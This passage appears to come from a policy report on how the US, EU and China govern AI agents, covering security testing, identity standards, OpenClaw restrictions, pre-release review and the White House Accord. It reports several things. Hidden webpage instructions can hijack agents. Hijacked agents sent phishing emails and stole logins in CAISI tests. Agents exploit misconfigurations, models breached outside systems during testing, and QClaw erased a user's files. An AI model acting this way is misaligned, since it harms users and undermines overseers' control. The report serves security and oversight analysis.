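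The results support using safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends combining fixed controls with defences that assess each situation. A payment limit in the bank's software is a fixed control and applies whatever the model has read. A second AI model that screens requests may catch subtler manipulation, but the same attack might fool both models, since some attacks in the competition worked on several models.

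Tests like these can also support treating a model's country of origin as a security issue. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. This is useful to a bank choosing a model. But CAISI's tasks include finding flaws in adversaries' AI and strengthening America's position in standards, so confirmation from a tester without those tasks would be valuable.

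### NIST's work since January 2026

In a request for information open until 9 March, NIST's CAISI asked about hijacking, ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions, and ways to manage the risks when an agent deals with people who are not its users, such as loan applicants. The request did not cover the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Respondents also thought that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The six agencies take a similar view but put less emphasis on adaptation. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

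Some respondents had an interest in the answer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that identity was a critical and "underexamined" part of agent security. It may well be right, but few identity specialists would have disagreed. The Frontier Model Forum identified large gaps in the guidance on how to give agents access to tools and how several agents can work together securely.

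Booth and colleagues published their identity paper in February for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products. They proposed applying existing standards instead of inventing new ones. These include OAuth, a common method for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data.

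The initial project covers only agents that organisations run on systems they control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It therefore covers a bank's loan agent but not an applicant's own agent, which might apply to ten banks within a minute. Yet the bank would find it much harder to establish whom the applicant's agent represents.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity systems, this time also covering consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and the rules on what it may do should be separate from the model that decides what to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

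NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy the tenets. The practice guide that would show organisations how to apply them has not yet been published, and NCCoE is accepting comments on *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* on a rolling basis. Consumer agents remain the hardest problem. If a customer gives an agent their password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Fisher and Galluzzo say that FIDO, an industry group that writes login standards, is in the early stages of developing separate authenticators for agents.

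In response to the summer's incidents, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices on 16 October for organisations that train and test agents. The practices came five months after the five-country guidance, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort to inform developers and deployers about reducing the risks from agents. They are new in covering events in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's rules or controls. They exclude events caused primarily by hijacking, because a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions.

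The three agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In the May guidance, limits on access served mainly to protect an organisation from someone who had taken over its agent. The October practices use the same limits to protect it from the agent itself, so two security agencies are now advising on what most engineers would call a safety problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October practices drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the White House's change of vocabulary.

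### China's registration platforms, protocol and mandatory standard

The register in the five-country guidance is an organisation's own list of the agents it has approved. China's Implementation Opinions go further, calling for agent registration platforms and an Agent Interconnection Protocol, a common method for connecting agents. A shared platform could let a bank check somebody else's agent, a problem NIST left out of its first project. It could also show officials who runs which agents. How well it would serve either purpose depends largely on whether registration is compulsory, whether it covers private individuals and who can search the records.

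The mandatory safety standard that China began drafting in July would have more force than anything NIST has planned. But if it only requires "appropriate" limits on access, a bank could learn more from NIST's voluntary practice guide.

The November pact by Huawei, Tencent and 18 other organisations is voluntary. They wrote it while the state was still drafting the standard, which gives them a chance to influence the result. If the drafters adopted the pact's narrower version of user control, the companies' voluntary promise would become law.

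### What European standards bodies are doing

European standards bodies seem to have done less work specific to agents. The six agencies recommend one European standard in their reading list, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British government code of practice, which is also on the list, and both cover AI in general. The list includes a catalogue of the ten main security risks for agents, but that comes from OWASP, a non-profit group of software security specialists.

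The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, which will have the most legal effect of any in Europe. These also concern high-risk AI in general, and their lateness helped delay the rules themselves. The Act requires them to cover accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, all of which matter for the loan agent. It is much less certain that they will help the bank decide how long a credential should last.

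| | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main texts | Five-country guidance, NIST's ten tenets | ETSI's baseline, standards for the AI Act | Mandatory safety standard, registration platforms, Agent Interconnection Protocol |
| Specific to agents? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Both published, but NIST's practice guide is still to come | Baseline published, AI Act standards late | Standard at the drafting stage, platforms and protocol planned |
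| How they could bind a company | Contracts and government purchasing | Presumption that a system meets the AI Act | Directly, in the case of the mandatory standard |

### Traceability and surveillance

Tracing an agent's actions requires records about people. The six agencies advise organisations to monitor an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions. Much of this is business information that a supervisor could already demand when the agent belongs to a bank, but a personal agent's records would include what its owner bought, which doctor they booked and what they wrote to friends. CAISI asked whether monitoring raised legal or privacy problems, as part of a question it marked as a priority for respondents with limited time.

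The case for traceability is strongest when an agent affects people who did not choose to use it. If nobody can link the agent to a person or company, the people it harms cannot sue anyone. The gym customer who lost a waiting-list place to somebody else's AI assistant would at least want the gym to know that an agent made the change, and for whom.

The link between an agent and its owner does not have to be public. A register could hold the owner's name, confirm to a website only that a responsible owner exists, and release the name to a court. This would deal with most fraud without helping shops build profiles of their customers. It would protect owners much less from a government that controls the register. Chinese agencies want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and officials with access to such a register could also use it to identify the owner of an agent that spreads political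 criticism.

American and European governments can also demand records from companies, and an intelligence agency co-wrote the advice to keep them. Logs held by thousands of companies are harder to search than a national register, but they are probably sufficient for most harms. Someone refused a loan, for example, knows which bank to complain about. A central register would be more useful for agents that operate across the open internet, where a website may not know who sent them.

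### Rival technical systems

An agent's identity is useful only where others accept it. If American agents rely on OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, and Chinese agents on the Agent Interconnection Protocol and Chinese registers, a Chinese buyer's agent may be unable to deal with an American supplier's. Large companies could afford to support both systems, but small ones might have to choose. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) treats the effect of security rules on the economics of AI as a key question, and the cost of duplicate systems would be part of that effect.

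Establishing trust is harder than writing software that translates between protocols. An American bank might refuse an agent whose identity came from a register supervised by the CAC, and a Chinese bank might be equally wary of an agent vouched for by an American technology company. Both governments also have commercial reasons to promote their own standards, because companies that already use the winning standard avoid the cost of redesigning their products. NIST lists American dominance among the aims of its agent initiative.

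The two sides' advice on controls is similar enough to make a limited agreement possible. International standards bodies could settle how an agent proves its identity and let each country decide which registers to accept. Passports work in roughly this way, since countries that distrust one another use the same format but each decides whom to let in.

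## Limits on agent use inside government and state firms

A government can bar AI agents from its own computers without a new law or technical standard. It employs civil servants, owns state banks and pays software suppliers, so it can often do this with a memo. In March 2026, Chinese agencies and state firms reportedly warned staff against installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that several local governments were promoting at the time. US officials used similar powers that year, but mainly against two AI suppliers.

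### Employer, owner and buyer

A rule for the public usually needs a legal basis and a way to punish violators, whereas an employer can tell staff what they may install. The US Department of the Interior (2026), for example, applied its policy on generative AI to all its employees, contractors and affiliates.

A government can change the terms on which it buys AI. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to review their contracts for language models and modify any that did not meet its new principles against "woke" AI, Government Executive (2025) reported. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The memo was not about agents, but officials could also use contract changes to limit what a supplier's agent may open or send.

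Mistaken bans also do less harm inside government. If an office bans a harmless tool, its staff lose some convenience and another memo can lift the ban, whereas a mistaken ban on private use could ruin companies. But managers don't have to publish an internal notice, so outsiders may struggle to find out what it forbids.

### OpenClaw in China

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, put OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. Users connect it to a language model of their choice and give it orders through a messaging app. It can then clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight.

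OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026. By mid-March, the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted it or a version of it, according to Fortune (2026). Tencent held a free installation session in Shenzhen that drew children and retirees, as Baptista reported in *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies, despite Beijing's security concerns*.

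Local governments also promoted OpenClaw. On 7 March Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to build an industry around it, with up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for a company, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan. Reuters reported that Futian, another Shenzhen district, had used OpenClaw to create an agent for civil servants' work.

On 10 March China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile". *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the team said an attacker who got in could easily take full control, and that hidden instructions on a webpage could trick the agent into revealing a device's system keys. The team advised institutions and individuals to take precautions but did not tell anyone to stop using the agent.

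#### What the reported notices restricted

News of firmer limits came by 11 March. Bloomberg's account, which appears in ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), describes notices to government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks. The notices differed:

- Some warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices.
- Others required approval before use.
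- Some banned certain employees, including some at state banks, from installing it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.
- Several told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, who could check the device and have the software removed.

One person told Bloomberg that the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the body that oversees state firms immediately answered questions. One of the two people who spoke to Reuters said regulators had told staff at state firms not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, at a government agency, had received only a warning and advice not to install it. The Wire China later wrote that regulators had banned the agent for employees of state firms and government agencies, which goes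 further than this evidence supports. It seems likely that some workplaces banned OpenClaw and others discouraged it, without a single national order.

#### The published advice

The published texts were milder and addressed a wider audience. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that a vulnerability database under the industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts" for offices, personal assistants and financial trading. On 17 March the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a safety manual for ordinary users. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) describes the manual's warnings about device takeover, data theft and malicious plugins. Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) reports that on 22 March the emergency team and an industry association advised people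 not to install OpenClaw on everyday work computers.

| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Audience | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March | Computer emergency team | Institutions and individuals | Published advice |
| By 11 March | Agencies and state firms | Their own staff | Reported notices, from advice to bans |
| 11 March | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Users | Published advice |
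| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | Users | Published advice |
| 22 March | Emergency team and industry association | Users, companies, cloud providers, developers | Published advice |
| 31 March | Standards committee TC260 | Users of open-source agents | Draft guide |
| 1 July | TC260 | Individuals and organisations | Final guide, voluntary |

TC260's draft guide covered agents from installation to removal. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) notes that the guide also dealt with "shadow agents", which employees deploy without approval. But it excluded commercial products, which was a serious gap because many of them were built on OpenClaw. The Wire China interviewed a consultant in Shanghai who asked QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw, to sort his files into two folders. QClaw permanently erased dozens of documents, including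 reports for his clients.

The final guide's title refers to "intelligent agents" in general. It calls for a security assessment before use, strict limits on permissions and the erasure of all data when an organisation retires an agent, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). MLex writes that the guide "requires" these steps, but USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* more accurately describes it as support for organisations that want to use agents in line with China's cybersecurity and data laws. Those laws are binding, so a state bank that ignored the guide and then leaked customer data would struggle to defend itself.

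### Promotion and warnings together

A district official who paid for OpenClaw projects and a regulator who warned against them could both claim to be following national policy. Longgang presented its measures as a way to carry out Beijing's "AI+" plan, and the central government wanted more than 70 per cent of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing to deploy agents by 2027. China Policy found that even a state-backed computing platform was giving OpenClaw users 10 million free tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

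The funding and the reported notices could coexist because they mostly addressed different people. The funding was for private developers, while the notices were for staff who handle state data. Security researchers worry about OpenClaw because it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to send information out. An office ban keeps state data away from OpenClaw while leaving start-ups free to experiment with their own files.

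Futian's agent for civil servants doesn't fit this division, and Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would end such projects. The restrictions do not seem to have ended government use altogether. In April a guide by AIIA (2026), a Chinese AI industry alliance, described pilots of OpenClaw-type agents in finance, manufacturing and government. The organisations ran them on private systems, cut off from outside networks and with minimal permissions. The officials probably objected mainly to employees installing agents on their own initiative.

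A Chinese state bank could forbid its credit officers from installing OpenClaw and still develop its own loan agent on an internal network. The restriction would protect the bank's files from a careless employee.

In March, China reportedly had more OpenClaw users than the United States, but by September the United States had more installations, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). The official limits may have contributed to OpenClaw's decline in China, although most of them did not apply to private users. Some of those users had other reasons to stop, such as lost files and large bills from agents that kept running in the background.

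### The phone that could use other companies' apps

Chinese companies had fought over an agent's access to apps a few months earlier. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE announced the Nubia M153, a smartphone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant in its operating system. According to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS let the assistant read the screen and tap buttons as if it were the phone's owner, so it did not need the cooperation of the companies whose apps it operated.

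Those companies soon resisted. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that WeChat, the messaging and payment app that most people in China depend on, logged users out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The app of the state-owned Agricultural Bank of China also reportedly blocked the assistant, as did Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay.

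The banks had a good security argument because they could not tell the agent's taps from the customer's. Users were worried too, especially after one showed in a video that his bank balance was visible on other devices logged in to Doubao.

Defenders of the phone thought the real issue was competition. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". If an agent orders the food, the user doesn't see the delivery app's advertisements or recommendations. This explanation fits the large platforms better than the banks. Tencent and Alibaba have been building their own agents, and in June 2026 WeChat began opening its in-app services to AI, as udn reported in *Doubao Phone Refused by More Than 100 Apps*.

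An agent can operate an app by reading the screen and imitating a person's taps, as Doubao does, or by using an interface that the app's owner has agreed to open. World Journal reports that Alibaba's agent, which uses agreed interfaces within Alibaba's own services, keeps a full log of its actions. Security is a sound reason to prefer an agreed interface, but it does not determine which competitors should be allowed to use one. A platform that makes that decision alone can favour its own agent.

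Other assistants besides Doubao also had broad access. Sacks describes a Chinese think tank's study of six phones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility permissions, which are designed to help people with disabilities operate a phone, and could see bank passwords and chat logs. Some phones switched these permissions off after a task, but others left them on.

Regulators said and did little in public. TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) quotes a source who said media reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives were untrue. Sacks heard from industry contacts in Beijing that officials wanted to watch the Doubao phone in use before deciding how to intervene. Meanwhile, ByteDance restricted the assistant's functions in finance, rewards and gaming.

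ByteDance let app developers refuse automated control when it launched a consumer version in September 2026. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 151 apps had done so by mid-October. Choi's *Doubao Restricts Financial Apps* gives a total of 155 a week later, including 66 from Tencent and 23 from Alibaba's group. By then Doubao was also limiting its control of banking, payment and lending apps without waiting for each company to object.

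The dispute showed that an owner's permission was not enough in practice to let an agent into an app. The app's developer could still block the agent, and needed no new rule to do so. A state bank can therefore limit agents in two ways, by telling employees not to install them and by blocking the agents its customers use. A borrower's own agent might then be unable to use any bank's app.

On 29 July TC260 published draft guidance documents on AI browsers and on how agents interact with other services, according to USITO (2026). The drafts are addressed to the companies that provide browsers, agents and tools, and these companies do not all want the same guidance.

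### How American agencies decide

US policy generally favors more use of AI in government. The White House said in an April 2025 fact sheet that the government would no longer impose "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" on its use of American AI. The budget office's policy memo, M-25-21, leaves many decisions to individual agencies, and the Federation of American Scientists calls its model more flexible than the one it replaced. An employee's freedom to use an agent therefore depends largely on which agency they work for.

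Some limits depend on the information being handled rather than the tool. On 30 March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the handling of government secrets, issued a notice on using AI with classified and other controlled information. ISOO (2026) accepted that agencies should adopt AI but noted that it was often spreading faster than they could write rules for it. The notice covers AI in general, but its approach makes sense for agents because a file is equally sensitive whichever program opens it.

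The US government has also approved some AI tools. In early March its human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management, added OpenAI's coding agent Codex and xAI's Grok to its public inventory of AI uses, FedScoop reported. The agency removed Anthropic's Claude at the same time, but a spokeswoman said the additions were already under way and did not replace Claude.

On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, including Claude, after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*, 2026). Agencies had six months to wind down existing deployments, but the health department cut off access at once. The Defense Department also announced that it would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security". According to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans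 Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), officials had historically used this label in high-stakes cases, including actions against foreign technology firms.

In the other major refusal, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies on 19 October to remove products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, along with outside services that use its models. The department feared that sensitive data could end up in China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory. The American order is public, unlike the Chinese notices on OpenClaw, and its restrictions on buying took effect immediately, Global Times reported.

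No federal order appears to name OpenClaw. In May, CISA and its foreign partners issued the first federal guidance specifically on the cybersecurity risks of agents, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). The guidance is voluntary.

China and the United States both cited security, but they had different concerns. Bloomberg found that Chinese warnings about OpenClaw focused mostly on the technology, especially how much an agent could access. The American orders focused on who supplied the model. A supplier ban is easy to state, but it misses much of the risk from agents. OpenClaw can run on models from several companies, so banning DeepSeek removes one option without changing what the agent can access. An access rule alone doesn't control where data goes, so an agent with modest permissions could still send everything it reads to a foreign server.

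### European public bodies

The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities that deploy AI, but it doesn't list which agents civil servants may install. It makes the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, responsible for supervising EU institutions. Because the Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, an agent that sorts an official's email would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it might read far more confidential material than one that assesses applications for welfare benefits.

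Each institution's or ministry's own IT and data protection rules determine whether staff may install that email agent. The EU cannot instruct 27 national civil services as their employer, the way Trump can instruct federal agencies. The AI Act is therefore a poor guide to how strict European public offices are with their staff. The Act does not cover British ministries, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the guidance that advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

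### Staff installations and contractors

A ban works best against people who would have installed an agent without much thought. It gives the IT department a reason to block the software and makes clear that employees can't approve it themselves. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported how many copies Chinese offices removed, so the effect on use is unknown.

Employees who find an agent useful can get around the rule, for example by forwarding documents to a personal laptop and having the agent summarise them at home, where the employer's network controls do not apply. The Chinese notices that covered personal phones on a company's network only partly closed this gap, because a phone can switch to mobile data. Asking employees to report existing installations is sensible, but those who expect punishment will be reluctant to do so. An approved agent with limited access might discourage secret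 use more than a stricter ban would, because most employees want to finish their work.

Restrictions that name specific products also cause problems. Tencent's WorkBuddy, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Moonshot's Kimi Claw all appeared within weeks of one another, and a notice that mentioned only OpenClaw would leave staff unsure whether they could use the others. A rule against any unapproved program that can read files and send messages would stay useful longer because it would also cover new products.

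Contractors are harder to control because they keep government information on their own systems. The Interior Department's policy covers contractors, and the DeepSeek order covers services from other companies. Such rules depend on suppliers knowing which model is inside each product they sell. A search limited to contracts with Anthropic, for example, would have missed one federal agency's use of Claude. The agency used it through a security product from Andesite AI, which ran it on Amazon's cloud, according to FedScoop.

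The state's power as a buyer also has legal limits. The Pentagon tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. An expert quoted by Bloomberg Government said the law behind the move was much narrower, allowing the department to restrict the use of Anthropic's products in defence work but not necessarily elsewhere. On that reading, a consultancy could keep Claude off a Pentagon project but use it for all its other clients. If its employees stored both sets of files on the same computers, the Pentagon would be relying on the consultancy to keep the agent out of the Pentagon files.

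## Testing and approval before release

When a government bans a supplier from its own offices, everyone else can still use that supplier's models. To keep a dangerous model or agent from the public, officials need a way to examine it before release and some power over what happens afterwards. As of early December 2026, American officials test AI models before release only if the developer agrees. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks themselves, and Chinese authorities require approval for public chatbots and for phones with built-in agents.

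### Four ways to check a product

In voluntary testing, a government laboratory examines a model that the developer has agreed to hand over, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. A legal duty to assess risk requires the developer to show a regulator that it has measured and reduced the dangers. An outside auditor checks whether a company's safeguards work as the company claims. Under a licensing system, nobody may release a product until an authority approves it. The American AI Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would come close to licensing the most powerful models.

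| Arrangement | Who tests | What they measure | After a bad result | Agents or models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing (CAISI, Executive Order 14409) | Government evaluators | Mainly skills useful for cyberattacks and weapons | The developer decides | Models, sometimes run as agents |
| Legal duty (EU AI Act and its code of practice) | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risks that could spread across the EU, including loss of control | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back | Models, with the tools they are likely to have |
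| Outside audit (White House Accord) | An auditor the company hires | Whether the company's controls work | The company fixes the problem | The company's controls over its models |
| Licence (Chinese device checks, American AI Security Act) | The manufacturer and the ministry in China, the NSA in the US bill | How an agent works with a device in China, dangerous skills in the US bill | No release | Agents on devices in China, models in the US bill |

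Most of these arrangements examine models because a few companies make them and a regulator can find those companies. But a developer doesn't know which accounts and payment systems a bank will later connect to the model, and those connections determine much of the damage the bank's loan agent can do.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can examine models before and after public release and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

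Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. Testers learn little about how well a model can write malware if it refuses to, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. CAISI can report bad results to the developer and other agencies, but the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. A bank that uses one of these models may therefore never learn what CAISI found.

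Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route, led by the Treasury and the security agencies. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials and the developer then choose some of those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defences before its wider release.

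The White House explicitly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. The order mentions agents only once, in a passage directing prosecutors to pursue people who use them to steal data. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that was good at designing toxins but poor at cyber operations would not meet it.

Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

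According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. Outsiders can't easily judge the last two risks because the threshold is classified and the administration kept the voluntary framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who takes part and how long a review lasts.

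Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture". The law firm also calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release, but that description overlooks CAISI's evaluations. The firm's point about architecture is stronger, because once the NSA has tests, staff and a routine for receiving models, Congress could make the review compulsory with a small change to the law.

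Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Competitors that saw this happen have a reason to show officials their next models early.

### A test that compared countries

CAISI also tests foreign models without agreements with their developers. It can test DeepSeek's models because the Chinese company publishes them for anyone to download. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment,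 the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The hijacking test evaluated agents, and it was useful for a company choosing a model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described CAISI's work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it concerns particular models from one company. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives and how fast people were adopting the models, so one report covered computer security, propaganda and market share.

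The figure is also out of date. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), NIST's next published evaluation of the company's work, covers capability and cost but not hijacking. CAISI placed the new model about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more. The later finding is some evidence that CAISI's measurements are honest, even when ministers use them for advertising, because a laboratory that only wanted to flatter American companies would be unlikely to publish it.

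CAISI ran V4's software and hacking tasks with the same standard agent program it used for every model, and capped how much text each model could process. These identical conditions make the comparison fair, but the results describe how a model behaves inside CAISI's program. A bank with different software and more tools might get better or worse behaviour from the same model.

### Audits under the White House Accord

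On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised four layers of control, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
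- An outside auditor or evaluator examines the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The controls are supposed to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the provision on hacking and unintended access to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta and OpenAI reported models that reached beyond their test environments. Although its text is about models, the Accord therefore deals with agents' conduct more directly than the June order does.

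Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had reversed direction, from government scrutiny in June to corporate "self-policing" in September. Legally, government scrutiny and self-policing can coexist. The NSA can look for dangerous skills in a model while an auditor checks whether the company would notice the model using them.

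On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

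The dates make the promises easier to check, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can still report that a control failed, but will find it hard to say that a control was too weak to begin with. Auditors are also hired by the companies they examine. Financial auditing has the same problem, but there the law punishes false reports, and the Accord contains no such rule.

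Some states have gone further. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Illinois passed a law in July that includes third-party audits of frontier developers. Whether such laws survive depends partly on Congress.

### The competing federal bills

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and the NSA would review covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. Developers would have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to complete a review, with one possible 30-day extension.

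Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating a rival proposal. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the proposal's main terms. Developers would test their frontier models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of the kinds named in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

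| | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government review before release? | Yes, for covered models | No |
| Evaluator | The NSA | Registered private evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| Dangers covered | Serious cyber threats, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that evade their developer's control |
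| Grounds for blocking a model | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Who decides | The NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| If officials do nothing | Release can go ahead once the deadline passes | Release can go ahead |

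Under Gottheimer's bill, a covered model stays off the market until the review ends, so delays hurt the developer. Under Anthropic's, the model goes on sale unless the government can persuade a judge that a catastrophe is near. This is hard to prove for a new model, since the clearest evidence of imminent danger usually comes from use. Gottheimer's bill stops short of requiring a licence, because the NSA can no longer block the model if it misses the deadline. The deadline protects companies from endless reviews, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let a dangerous model through.

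Anthropic's draft is broader in one respect, because it covers models that escape their developer's control. The reviews in Gottheimer's bill, as MeriTalk describes them, would cover dangerous skills that someone might use. The summer's break-ins during testing resemble a loss of control more than misuse by a person. Neither bill would address a loan agent that rejected creditworthy applicants, because its mistakes would be neither sudden nor deadly.

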